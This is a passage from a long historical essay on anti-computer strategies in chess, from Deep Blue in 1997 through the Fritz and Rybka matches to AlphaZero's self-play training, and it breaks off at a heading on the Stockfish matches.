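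Kasparov's win in the first game of the 1997 match was closer than it looked. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the exchange of queens if it had searched a few plies deeper. An early defeat in 1996 had made Kasparov change his approach, but this win reinforced his mistaken beliefs about Deep Blue.

### Game 2: a closed position

For game 2, with Black, Kasparov judged that more offbeat play would be too risky. He chose the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest and best-explored openings, and accepted that Deep Blue would have it in its opening book. He picked a closed variation, in which he expected the machine to have difficulty finding a plan.

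According to the moves in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, Deep Blue locked the centre with a pawn advance on move 16. On move 19 it pushed its a-pawn to a4, where it attacked a black pawn on b5. From then on it could exchange those pawns and open the a-file. The 3-ply program in Berliner's example opens such a file too early, but Deep Blue first put both rooks on the a-file behind the pawn, which it had done by move 25. It made the exchange only on move 36, 34 plies after the pawn had reached a4.

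A 12-ply search could not have connected those two moves. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation function gave credit for rooks on a file that might open later, so each preparatory move raised the score by itself.

The move that disturbed Kasparov most came next, on move 37. Deep Blue could have gone after his pawns with its queen, but it moved a bishop to e4, which took away his last chance of active play. Kasparov wrote that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term gain and shown "a very human sense of danger". At a press appearance after game 3, he suggested that a human might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who worked on game programs, concluded that Deep Blue's search fully explained the move. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three. Its first choice was the queen move, but the score fell as the search went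 deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the material. The bishop move kept the gains without allowing this. Schaeffer and Plaat were impressed that the evaluation function correctly weighed the material against the activity.

Kasparov resigned on move 45. By the next day, people analysing the game on the Internet had found that he could have drawn by giving up a piece to reach perpetual check, an endless series of checks that White's king could not escape. The line was long, included some quiet moves, and lay slightly beyond Deep Blue's search. Kasparov missed it too, and explained that he had trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not overlook a draw.

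Kasparov underestimated Deep Blue and then overestimated it in the same game. He expected it to be helpless in a closed position, but it outplayed him. He then credited it with perfect tactics just when it had made an ordinary horizon error.

### Games 3 to 5

The next three games were draws, but Kasparov's method seems to have worked better in them than he later admitted. In game 3, after 1.d3, he quickly got a dominating position, but he then gave up a pawn and never came close to winning. In game 4 Deep Blue played without a plan, much as it had in 1996, and Kasparov reached an endgame that looked winning. Short of time, he missed at least one win. In game 5 Deep Blue offered a strange exchange of queens that left Kasparov with the better pawns and the initiative, but it escaped with perpetual check.

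Kasparov wrote that game 2 had "left a scar" and that he never regained his usual concentration. Chabris writes in *Brave New Chess World* that the missed draw gave Kasparov, who already feared the machine's powers, reason to doubt his own as well.

### Game 6: a gamble or a slip

The last game took about an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played, and on his seventh move he pushed his h-pawn to attack a knight. Players usually brought out a bishop first. Deep Blue gave up the knight for a pawn on e6, which left Kasparov's king stuck in the centre, blocked by his own pieces. He resigned on move 19.

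People close to the match disagreed about why he did it. Khodarkovsky, one of Kasparov's advisers, called it a gamble during the game, saying Kasparov was counting on the computer's tendency to avoid being behind in material. Newborn gives the same account. The Chess Programming Wiki records Hsu's similar suggestion that the pawn move was a deliberate anti-computer move, since the programs Kasparov knew could not play the refutation properly. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played two moves in the wrong order, and pointed to the horror on his face when he realised. According to Chabris, Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed this.

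If Kasparov's move was a gamble that Deep Blue wouldn't make the sacrifice, it was a poor one, even against a machine that overvalued material. The blunder and the reply to it were well known, and a program can play a sacrifice stored in its opening book without understanding it. Deep Blue's team was revising that book throughout the match. If the move was a slip, the game isn't evidence of how Deep Blue handled sacrifices, but it does show the risk of playing an unfamiliar opening, because Kasparov was much more likely to mix up moves in a defence he hardly ever played.

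### Was the machine too strong?

After losing the 1997 match, Kasparov wrote that it had proved "there should be no special anticomputer strategy". He said that to beat Deep Blue he needed only to play great chess, with thoroughly checked openings and full concentration. He wanted a rematch, and this explanation let him blame the strategy rather than his playing strength. But Schaeffer and Plaat, who had no such interest, agreed with much of it. They believed that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances, and they blamed his choice of openings and his refusal to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs.

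In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, describes going through the 1997 games with the commercial program Fritz on a laptop while preparing for his own match against Fritz. When a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same one as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. In positional decisions it usually chose a slightly better one. Kramnik was shocked that Kasparov had lost, and remained convinced that Kasparov had been much the stronger player. But he ran this test several years after the match, when programs had improved. In 1997 Kasparov wrote that no other program could yet judge the critical position of game 2 correctly. So Deep Blue could have been unremarkable by the standards of 2001 and still have badly surprised a player who had practised against the programs of 1997.

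The 1997 score was too close to settle whether Kasparov's anti-computer strategy worked. Winning 3½ points out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points, and a different result in one game would have reversed it. The games are more informative. Game 2 is strong evidence that Deep Blue could now play at least some closed positions well, so closing the position was no longer a sound plan in itself. Games 4 and 5 are evidence that it still played aimlessly in other quiet positions. Kasparov's method kept producing advantages, but he then had to convert them against an opponent that defended very accurately and did not tire. For that he needed positions he knew well, and he had given those up by his choice of openings.

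It is harder to say how much the secrecy mattered. Newborn thinks that recent games would have helped Kasparov less than he imagined, because Deep Blue's style of play had changed so little. Yet a few games like the second game of the 1997 match would have shown him that closed positions were no longer safe, which was what he most needed to know. Kasparov also wrote that the Deep Blue team claimed to have software for altering the program's style and evaluation from game to game. In 1996 his great advantage had been that he could adapt during a match and the machine could not, and IBM had now removed much of that advantage.

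Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch and for the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent beforehand. IBM retired the machine around the end of that summer, so he never got to try his own style against it. When Kramnik played Fritz in 2002, he had a copy of the program to practise against.

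## Kramnik and Kasparov against Fritz, 2002 to 2006

From 2002 to 2006 the main opponent of the world's best players was Fritz, a commercial program that ran on ordinary processors. Kramnik drew 4–4 with it in Bahrain in October 2002, and Kasparov drew 2–2 with a later version in New York in November 2003. Kramnik then lost 4–2 to a third version in Bonn in late 2006. Anti-computer play won three games in the first two matches and none in Bonn.

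### Practising with a copy of the program

Kramnik had almost all the advantages that Kasparov had lacked in 1997. David Levy listed the terms, with some disapproval, in *Do not pass Go* (Mail & Guardian, 2002). Frans Morsch, who wrote Fritz, had to freeze the code several months before the match. Kramnik received a copy and could train against it on the same eight-processor machine that Fritz would use in Bahrain. If a game reached move 56, he could adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with Fritz, which would show him the moves his opponent was likely to play.

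According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Fritz team could change only the program's opening-book preferences. So if Kramnik found a type of position that his copy played badly, he could expect the program to play it badly in the match too. This let him search at home for the kind of repeatable win that Shannon had worried about in 1950.

Fritz may not have been the best program of 2002. Levy thought the obvious opponent for Kramnik was Shredder, the world computer champion when negotiations began. Fritz had qualified by beating another program, Junior, after losing the first five games of their match. In Bahrain it examined about 3.5 million positions a second, less than 2% of Deep Blue's speed in 1997, but Kramnik had compared the two and was convinced that Fritz chose better moves.

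### Exchanging queens early

Kramnik's main idea was to exchange queens as soon as he could. Queens create most of the checks and double attacks in a game, so without them a human has fewer tactics to miss and slow plans matter more. The exchange also helps the engine, because it can search deeper when there are fewer legal moves. If the average number of legal moves falls from 35 to 25, Fritz can search 12 plies in three minutes instead of 10, according to Marsland's formula. Kramnik was betting that two extra plies would not help much in positions where the important events lay 20 or 30 plies away.

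In game 1 Kramnik chose the Berlin Defence, and the queens came off on move 8. ChessBase, which publishes Fritz, reported in *The Berlin Wall Holds. Short Draw in Game 1* (2002) that Fritz's pawn advantage was useless because Kramnik's blockade kept Fritz's king out. Fritz's search did not detect this in time to avoid the blockade, and the players agreed a draw on move 28.

Fritz made a stranger error in Game 2, moving a developed bishop back to its starting square on move 12. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) explains that Fritz rated a knight retreat as Kramnik's best reply, after which it would have repeated the position and accepted a draw. Minimax search predicts the opponent's replies using the engine's own evaluation of positions. Kramnik rated his position more highly than Fritz did, so he played on and kept the extra time Fritz had given him. He still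 had to survive a tactical sequence starting on move 27, which he said he had never imagined, before he reached a winning king-and-pawn ending.

In game 3 Fritz had White and got a comfortable position from the opening. But the queens were off the board and the pawn structure was rigid, and ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) reports that Fritz had no useful plan. Kramnik spent more than half an hour on his 18th move, a knight move that led to exchanges and left Fritz passive. Fritz replied with a pawn move that weakened its structure, and Kramnik said he knew then that he was winning. His rooks took control of the centre, and he again exchanged down to a won pawn ending.

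Both wins exploited the same weakness. A pawn ending usually depends on which side promotes a pawn first, and the promotion can be far beyond the engine's search depth when the exchanges leading to the ending begin. The engine then has to rely on its evaluation function to distinguish a lost pawn ending from a level one, and material is a poor guide to the difference.

Kramnik won a pawn in game 4 as well, but Fritz defended the rook ending precisely and drew. Kohlmeyer's eyewitness account, *20 years ago* (2022), reports that the computer failed during this game, resumed after 15 minutes on one processor instead of eight, and still held the draw. The lost processors evidently didn't matter much in a simple ending where Fritz only had to defend.

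### The second half in Bahrain

Kramnik led 3–1, and Morsch complained that Fritz kept getting the positions Kramnik wanted. ChessBase's *Fritz Tries a New Twist and Earns a Draw in Game 4* states that the team needed to keep the queens on the board and reach tactical positions. The opening book was enough to do this, and Kohlmeyer notes that there were no early queen exchanges in the second half of the match. The program's search and evaluation had not changed, so part of Kramnik's success had depended on the team letting him choose the type of position.

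In game 5 Fritz kept its queen and put Kramnik under pressure. According to ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002), he was heading for a long but probably drawn ending, with 15 minutes left for six moves. He had already considered and rejected a queen move to c4, but he came back to it, forgot what was wrong with it, and played it. The move offered an exchange of queens but allowed a knight check that won a piece within three plies, and he resigned at once.

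Kramnik still led by a point before game 6. He reached a good position with most of the pieces on the board, thought for 42 minutes on move 17, and two moves later sacrificed a knight to expose Fritz's king. He later said that he could not resist the beauty of the idea and that the game might have become the best of his life. Kohlmeyer thinks he was angry about his blunder in game 5 and took too many risks.

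The sacrifice gave Fritz the sort of position it played best. There were checks and threats on almost every move, and a defence existed if the defender could calculate it. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) gives the line that Kramnik had expected to win, in which Black wins with a bishop move 19 plies after the sacrifice. Kramnik noticed this early enough to choose another line, but he was then short of time in a bad position, and he resigned on move 34.

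Kramnik may have resigned game six too early. ChessBase's *Did Mig find a draw for Kramnik in game six?* (2002) reports on the chess writer Mig Greengard's work on the final position, and later analysis suggests that Fritz could not have forced a win. Kasparov had also resigned too early in game 2 against Deep Blue.

In game 7 Kramnik went back to his original approach and reached what ChessBase's *News flash* (2002) calls a typical anti-computer position, but he could not exploit it and ended up defending for a draw. Game 8 was also drawn. If he had drawn game 5 instead of blundering, he would have won the match 4½–3½.

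### Kasparov's locked pawn chain

A year later, Kasparov played X3D Fritz, which ran on four 2.8 GHz processors. The match was partly an advertisement for three-dimensional displays, so Kasparov wore special glasses to see a board that seemed to float in front of him, and he spoke his moves aloud. He drew game 1, lost game 2 and won game 3 in a closed position that Fritz played about as badly as any strong program has in public.

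On move 6 Kasparov pushed a pawn to c5, which blocked part of the board straight away. Fritz then closed the rest itself by advancing a pawn to e4 on move 10. After Kasparov's 12th move the pawns stood like this:

| File | White pawn | Black pawn |
|---|---|---|
| b | b6 | b7 |
| c | c5 | c6 |
| d | d4 | d5 |
| e | e3 | e4 |

Each pawn in the table blocks the one facing it, so the pawns on four of the eight files could not advance. White had more room on the queenside (the a- to d-files) and could attack Fritz's pawn on a5. Black had more room on the kingside. Fritz therefore needed to push its f- and g-pawns and open a line there to make its pieces active before Kasparov broke through on the queenside. ChessBase calls this Black's only possible plan, but Fritz never started it.

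Müller, in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)*, his notes to the game, recommends preparing or playing the f-pawn advance at several points between moves 14 and 21. The pawn was still on its original square when the game ended on move 45. In fact, after closing the centre, Fritz made only one more pawn move, a forced-looking capture on a6. Its pieces meanwhile moved around like this:

| Black piece | Squares visited from move 12 onwards |
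|---|---|
| Queen | d8, d7, e6, h6, g6, e6, d7 |
| Dark-squared bishop | e7, d6, e7, h4, g5, h6 |
| Light-squared bishop | c8, e6, d7, c8, b7 |
| King, after castling | g8, h8, g8, h8 |

One of these trips, to d6, had a purpose. It set a trap, since Kasparov would have lost his queen if he had captured the bishop. He left it alone and the bishop went back. Kasparov took the pawn on a5 on move 16, walked his king to b2 behind his pawns, and then pushed his a-pawn from a3 to a6 between moves 27 and 29. Müller points out how carefully Kasparov removed every tactical chance before each step. Kasparov won a second pawn on move 43.

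Fritz's team resigned two moves later. The program still put White only about a pawn and a half ahead, which is understandable from the material alone, since each side had a queen, two rooks and three minor pieces (bishops or knights), and Kasparov had one extra pawn. But Fritz could not stop him from doubling his rooks on the a-file and breaking in. In ChessBase's sample line, the b-pawn becomes unstoppable after 16 plies (eight moves by each side) and needs two more moves to promote.

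Fritz's passivity has a similar explanation. To open a line on the kingside, it had to move a knight out of the way, push the f-pawn to f5, support it with the g-pawn, push again to f4 and exchange on e3. The exchange comes on ply 9 at the earliest, and any benefit from the open file several moves later. Until then, the plan consists of pawn moves that expose Black's king. Müller wondered whether the programmers had stopped Fritz from weakening its king's position. If the evaluation function deducted points for such moves, moving the queen back and forth would have scored better than the right plan on almost every move.

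The Washington Times (2003) compares the game with one from the 1948 world championship, in which Paul Keres, playing Black against Samuel Reshevsky, reached the same position after 11 moves. Keres advanced on the kingside, beginning with his h-pawn, and won. Müller thinks Black may have been strategically lost by move 7, which is hard to reconcile with Keres's win. Even if Müller is right, Fritz had a much better defence than the one it played.

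Yet Fritz had played a closed position well in game 2. When it locked the centre on move 10, the commentators thought it was helping Kasparov. ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout* reports that it then played a series of good moves, the same ones strong human spectators were suggesting. That position suited it better because White's natural plan was to advance pawns on the wing away from its own king.

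Kasparov was at least level until move 32, when he was short of time and moved one rook, leaving the other undefended. Fritz exploited the mistake in three plies. Levy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, partly blamed the virtual board, because Kasparov announced his moves aloud and couldn't change his mind after seeing the piece on its new square. If Kasparov had drawn that game, he would have won the match 2½–1½.

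### Hydra and Bilbao

Other strong players were already doing much worse. In October 2004 three grandmasters played Hydra, Fritz and Junior in Bilbao and lost 8½–3½. In June 2005 Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, drew one game and lost five against Hydra in London. Under the Elo formula, a 5½–½ score corresponds to a rating lead of more than 400 points, although six games are far too few to measure so large a gap.

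The Austrian programmer Chrilly Donninger and his team developed Hydra with backing from Abu Dhabi. Like Deep Blue, it used special chess hardware, and published figures for its speed range from 150 to 200 million positions a second. It was not on sale, so Adams could not search for its weaknesses at home as Kramnik had done with Fritz. His defeat shows how badly a world-class player could now fare without such preparation, but it is poor evidence of what a prepared specialist could still achieve.

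The second Bilbao event, in November 2005, matched three former world champions of FIDE, the international chess federation, against the programs Hydra, Fritz and Junior. The programs won 8–4. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz on 21 November is generally regarded as the last by a human over a leading engine at a slow time limit in a game that started with all the pieces on the board.

### Bonn, 2006

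Kramnik again had a copy of Fritz to practise with before the Bonn match. During the match, the program ran on a small computer. Müller (2020) recalls in *Historical riddle* that it stood in a lift behind the stage so that the noise of its fans would not disturb Kramnik.

Kramnik got the endgame he wanted in game 1. The queens came off on move 17, and by move 28 he had a knight and five pawns against Fritz's bishop and five pawns. The game ended in a draw. Chess Daily News' *Position after 37.Kf3* reached what seemed the natural conclusion, that Kramnik had steered for an endgame and Fritz had held it without any problem.

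That verdict was wrong. In 2020 Müller asked ChessBase's readers whether Kramnik could have won, and published the answer in *Solution to the historical riddle* (Müller, 2020). Fritz's king move on move 28 turned a level position into a losing one. Kramnik's next move kept the win, but his a-pawn push on move 30 allowed Fritz to hold the draw. He should have advanced his e-pawn one square to drive the bishop away, or moved his king. Müller was 99% confident in this conclusion, after several readers had reached it separately with modern engines.

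The winning line was hard to find. Its main variation continues to move 46, and White doesn't win a pawn until 19 plies after Fritz's mistake, so Fritz may well have made an ordinary horizon error. Kramnik missed the win during the game, and experts studying the ending away from the board, including Müller himself, also made mistakes in earlier published analyses.

In game 2 of the 2006 match, Kramnik was level or slightly better with Black. On move 34 he moved his queen to e3, offering to exchange queens, and Fritz checkmated him on the next move. His worst blunders in both matches against Fritz were offers to exchange queens, a strategy meant to keep him safe.

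The other games gave Kramnik few chances. In game 3 Fritz sacrificed a pawn for long-term activity and, according to ChessBase's *Kramnik vs Deep Fritz* (2006), was pressing for a win before Kramnik drew. Programs of the early 1990s rarely made that kind of sacrifice. The Washington Times (2006) judged that Fritz was now very good at the quiet manoeuvring Kramnik kept aiming for, so even near-perfect play brought him only draws.

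Kramnik needed a win in game 6 to level the match and chose the Sicilian Defence, a sharp reply to White's first move. On move 21 Fritz moved a knight in a way the watching grandmasters had not expected, then broke open the centre on move 25 and soon won a pawn. ChessBase reports that the grandmasters and Kramnik admired its play. Kramnik resigned after Fritz's 47th move. The game shows how strong Fritz had become in general, but it doesn't test the old anti-computer methods, because Kramnik had deliberately given them up.

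### Fewer engine errors or human blunders?

Raw speed doesn't explain the change very well, as the published figures show:

| Year and opponent | Program | Hardware | Positions per second | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, Kasparov | Deep Blue | 480 chess chips | 200 million | 2½ of 6 |
| 2002, Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 8 processors | 3.5 million | 4 of 8 |
| 2003, Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 4 processors | no figure | 2 of 4 |
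| 2005, Adams | Hydra | special chess hardware | 150–200 million | ½ of 6 |
| 2006, Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2 dual-core processors | 8 million | 2 of 6 |

Fritz became a little more than twice as fast between Bahrain and Bonn. That is worth about 120 rating points by Newborn's rule of thumb, the same lead that a 4–2 score implies, but the agreement is luck. If Kramnik had not overlooked a mate in one, the Bonn score would probably have been 3½–2½, which implies a lead of about 60 points. His rating had also fallen by roughly 50 points since 2002.

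Accounts of the Bonn match usually give Fritz's search depth in the middlegame as 17 to 18 plies. By Marsland's formula, a full search to 17 plies at 8 million positions a second would take nearly four months per move. Fritz reached that depth in minutes because it discarded most lines early. It searched one position for every 25 that Deep Blue had searched, yet looked further ahead along the lines it kept. Four years of hardware gains contributed to the improvement, but better rules for choosing what to search probably contributed more.

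A stronger engine could beat anti-computer players by making fewer of the errors they relied on or, as Deep Thought may have done against Levy, by punishing their mistakes before they could exploit its own. The second explanation fits the decisive blunders by Kramnik and Kasparov, who made one in each match. Each blunder lost within three plies and was the kind of mistake a tired human is always liable to make over five or six hours, rather than a deep strategic failure.

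Kramnik blundered as many times in Bahrain in 2002 as in Bonn in 2006, but in Bahrain he made up for it with two wins, and in Bonn he won no games. The games suggest that Fritz's errors had become rarer and harder to punish. Accounts of the Bonn match describe nothing like Fritz's bishop retreat of 2002 or its 30 moves of shuffling in 2003. Fritz did make a losing mistake in game 1 at Bonn, but to exploit it Kramnik had to find a plan that analysts did not work out for 14 years.

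The old kind of weakness had not completely disappeared by 2006. Kramnik reached a queenless ending by his usual method, and the engine misplayed it, giving him a winning position. But he had only two or three moves to notice, whereas in Bahrain he had had most of a game. If he had won that ending and seen the mate, the match would have finished level. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he wrote that beating a top program in 2006 was difficult but "still not totally impossible", and that he thought it had become so within two or three years.

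## Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 blitz win over Rybka

Ponomariov's win in 2005 was the last by a human at a slow time limit, but anti-computer play still worked in fast online games. In 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, on the Internet Chess Club. Each side had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. Nakamura, playing Black, gave checkmate on move 271, so he averaged less than 0.7 seconds per move.

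Blitz usually favours the engine because a human has little time to check tactics. But in a locked position there are few tactics to check, and a human who only has to wait can move almost instantly.

### Two rooks for nothing

Rybka opened with the Grob, a weak first move that pushes the g-pawn two squares. According to Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura did not try to punish it. He invited Rybka to advance its pawns and gain space, and Rybka did so until the pawns blocked each other completely.

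Nakamura then gave up both rooks for minor pieces. By Shannon's values, a rook is worth two points more than a bishop or knight, so the two trades moved the material count four points in Rybka's favour. But rooks need open files, and this position had none. As in a fortress, a deeper search would not have corrected the count.

Rybka could find no way through, and the game was about to be drawn under the fifty-move rule. To avoid the draw, it played a pawn break, a pawn advance meant to open the position. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, also by Copeland, adds that the break gave up a pawn. Copeland considers it a serious but not yet fatal error. Rybka could still have set up a fortress, but it was extremely short of time and missed the chance. Nakamura broke through and promoted most of his pawns to bishops. A poster in the forum thread *This has to be a very weak computer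 NOT the program* counted six bishops, of which Nakamura needed only two to give mate.

Nakamura had practised this. In February 2008 the chess writer Dana Mackenzie discussed a reader's report that Nakamura was locking positions against an online computer and drawing by the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind. The computer was rated about 3600 and Nakamura about 3300. The Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.15 at that gap, so every draw raised his rating. A commenter on Mackenzie's *More on computers and humans* (2008) replied that Nakamura didn't care about the points and played these games as training in locking positions. Copeland, who watched many such games live, remembers players finding the right plans by trial and error while the engine repeated its mistakes from one game to the next.

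### How refusing a draw can lose

An engine can misjudge a locked position without losing anything as a result, as Mackenzie's own 2004 game shows. Playing Black against Fritz 7, which was set to a reduced rating of 2400, he blundered away two rooks for minor pieces. Fritz could have won by opening a file for its rooks, but it delayed the necessary pawn moves and then played them in the wrong order. By move 45 the position was completely blocked.

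Fritz then moved its pieces about for 49 moves and pushed a pawn to b3 on move 94, which restarted the fifty-move count. After another 48 moves, it pushed a pawn to d5 on move 142. The game was drawn on move 192. Fritz had delayed the draw twice without losing, because neither pawn move gave Mackenzie a way to break through.

The timing of those pawn moves follows from how an engine compares scores. Suppose an engine scores a drawn, locked position at +2. It can wait with its pieces, or make a pawn move that it scores at +0.5 but that loses.

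| | Engine's score for waiting | Engine's score for the pawn move | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifty-move draw is beyond the search | +2 | +0.5 | wait |
| The engine's last turn before the draw | 0 | +0.5 | pawn move |
| True result | draw | loss | |

The limit is 100 plies, so a 10-ply search does not reach the draw until 90 plies have passed. Before then, waiting looks much better than the pawn move. Once the draw comes within range, the engine may still postpone the pawn move for a few turns, but eventually it has to choose between the draw, scored at 0, and the pawn move, scored at +0.5. It plays the pawn move and loses. If it had scored that move correctly, it would have taken the draw, even if it still scored the locked position at +2.

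The +0.5 evaluation therefore harms the engine only because the engine scores the alternative, a draw, lower. An opponent can exploit this by provoking the losing pawn move, but not by merely locking the board and drawing.

Nakamura's win fits this pattern, but Rybka's shortage of time is a rival explanation. One poster in the forum thread suspected that after 180 moves Rybka was searching only a ply or two. Another disagreed and pointed to Nakamura's knowledge of openings and Rybka's expected replies. Lack of time probably explains why Rybka missed the fortress after its pawn break, but it is a less convincing explanation for the misjudged locked position. Mackenzie gave a blocked position from his own game to the newer Fritz 9 at full strength, and after 15 minutes it still put White 2.6 points ahead. He wrote that any human player could see within 15 seconds that White could not open lines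 for the rooks. The engine and position were different, but the example shows that more thinking time does not always correct this kind of error.

A game between two engines shows a milder version of the same problem. The Chess Improver's *The computer plays the exchange sacrifice* (2013) describes a tournament game in which Gull, rated 3063, played White against Komodo, rated 3086. Komodo gave up a rook for a knight and a pawn, which left Gull a point ahead by Shannon's count, although the position was level. Both engines then shuffled their pieces. Gull avoided a repetition by pushing a pawn to a4, which weakened its pawn on b3 and gave Komodo's knight access to b4. It later advanced another pawn to h5, where Komodo's bishop could attack it.

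Neither advance lost by force, and Gull could still have resisted on move 61. Instead it let Komodo's queen reach h2, and Gull's position collapsed, though Komodo needed about 50 more moves to win. The game is weaker evidence than Nakamura's because so much went wrong after Gull refused the draw. But it shows that avoiding a draw can hurt an engine even without a human opponent, a shortage of time or a fully locked board.

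### Contempt

Programmers can also make an engine avoid draws with a setting called contempt. An engine with contempt set to 0.3 scores a draw as −0.3 for itself instead of 0. It will therefore choose a move it scores at −0.2 over a repetition, even though that score means its position is slightly worse than its opponent's.

In the table's example, contempt does not change the engine's final choice, because +0.5 is already higher than 0. Rybka's pawn break is therefore not evidence that anyone had turned contempt on. The setting would not have stopped Rybka from taking the rooks either, because it changes only the scores of draws that the search reaches, and the draw was still far beyond Rybka's search.

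Engines have good reason to use contempt against weaker opponents, because a draw loses them rating points. TransWarp, an Internet Chess Club account that Nakamura often played against, ran Deep Rybka 3 by the autumn of 2008. Against grandmasters rated 500 to 600 points below it, it gained about 1 rating point for a win and lost 15 for a draw and 31 for a defeat. A win was therefore 16 points better than a draw and a defeat 16 points worse, so playing on made sense whenever TransWarp was more likely to win than to lose.

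That is nearly always true against a much weaker player. TransWarp's operator found that raising the contempt setting made Rybka take more risks and helped it break blockades. But it may not be true in a position a specialist has deliberately locked, because the rating difference describes average results over all kinds of positions, and the specialist has chosen one that the engine plays much worse than usual.

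### Keeping the board open

The most direct countermeasure is to stop the engine from locking the board. Suppose it can push a pawn past an enemy pawn, which gains space and scores +0.6, or exchange the two pawns, which scores +0.5. If the evaluation function deducts 0.2 for each pair of pawns that block each other, the push drops to +0.4 and the engine exchanges. This penalty works early, while the engine can still exchange pawns, and requires no deeper search.

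A closed position is sometimes the better choice, so an engine that avoids it may do better against Nakamura but worse against another engine. Programmers could make this avoidance optional. Ed Schröder's program Rebel, for instance, had an "anti-GM" option for games against grandmasters.

A different approach is to reduce the engine's score as the fifty-move count rises. A simple version is

adjusted score = score × (100 − n) / 100

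where n is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. A position scored at +2 then counts as +1 after 50 plies and +0.5 after 75. The engine no longer gives full credit for an advantage that it has failed to use, and it has a reason to look for progress before the last moment.

This helps if a sound pawn break exists and the engine keeps postponing it, but not if every break loses. In the earlier example, after about 75 plies instead of at the very end, the engine would start to score the pawn move above waiting, and it would lose sooner. The rule also doesn't stop the engine from taking a useless rook, because a capture resets the count to zero and the extra material gets its full score again.

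Mackenzie suggested a routine that would recognise a completely blocked position, so that an engine with extra material could avoid it. But he saw that many positions are only almost blocked. In his game against Fritz, White could still try to bring the queen and rooks behind the b-pawn, advance it to b4 and give up a rook for a minor piece to open lines. Mackenzie looked at several versions of this plan and thought Black could probably stop them with precise piece placement. A routine that looked only for locked pawns would miss the plan, while checking every such sacrifice would duplicate much of the engine's search.

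### The other specialists

Copeland recalls that the Russian grandmaster Rustemov, known online as Goldmund, also closed positions to get draws against the engine. Rustemov later played a long series against TransWarp with Deep Rybka 3. By November 2008 he had scored 10 points in 236 games, about 4%. Both of his blitz wins came on time, one of them after the engine froze in the opening.

TransWarp's other opponents did about as badly. It had scored 1,422 points from 1,472 games at various speeds, or nearly 97%. Only four of its seven blitz losses ended in checkmate. Without a matching record for the earlier version, these figures can't show how much the new one reduced the specialists' scores. Nakamura's absence also makes comparison harder, since he was apparently the most successful specialist.

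Some of the remaining draws came from replaying whole games. In October 2008 the Egyptian grandmaster Bassem Amin played more than 80 games in a row against TransWarp and found a line that led to a draw. He played the identical game three times, gaining 15 rating points each time. He later said he thought he had found a win in the same position, but the operator had already changed the opening book. This weakness was much easier to fix than an engine's misjudgment of locked positions.

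Later engines could win even when giving large handicaps. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 in May 2025 to a version of the neural-network engine Leela that started each game without a knight. By July 2025, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur who calls his approach "antichess", had played 8,731 games against a version without its queen, most at one minute a side. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Restrepo, 2025), he says he has lost to it many times and gives one of the games. He built a solid wall of pawns on c3, d4, e3 and f4, but Leela used its h- and g-pawns to open a line to his king and won in 25 moves.

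## Neural networks replace hand-written evaluation, 2017 to 2026

Until 2017 the leading engines judged positions by rules that programmers had written and tuned. A rule such as a penalty for locked pawns could fix a known fault, but someone first had to notice the fault and write a formula for it. Klein (2022) mentions in *Neural Networks for Chess* that Hsu built such a rule into Deep Blue's chips, for files that were still closed but might open later. This rule may explain why Deep Blue prepared its rooks so patiently in game 2 against Kasparov. Other knowledge was much harder to write down. When Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the engine Shredder, asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves, the player said only, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

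AlphaZero, which Google's subsidiary DeepMind presented in December 2017, had no hand-written chess knowledge beyond the rules. It learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

### How AlphaZero learned to evaluate

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, uses both. From the current position, the program keeps following the move with the highest

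Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

until it reaches a position it has not examined before. Q is the average value the search has found behind that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program uses the result to update the averages of all the moves that led there.

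An invented search with c = 1.5 might look like this after 100 visits:

| Move | P | N | Q | Formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.25 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The search next visits C, which it has visited little so far. It will visit C more if C's average stays high and return to the other two moves if the average drops. In a match, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

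The same search produces the training data. The program plays a game against itself and stores every position, along with the share of visits each move received and the final result. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its values closer to the results. The improved network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

Training labels every position in a game with the game's final result, even if the decisive event came 80 plies later. If an arrangement of pawns and pieces usually leads to defeat, the network therefore learns to give it a low value, and the search does not have to reach the defeat. Levy and Kasparov had relied on engines failing to connect such arrangements with later defeats. However, the network can learn this connection only from the kinds of positions that occur in its own games, and an opponent may steer for other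 kinds.

### The matches with Stockfish

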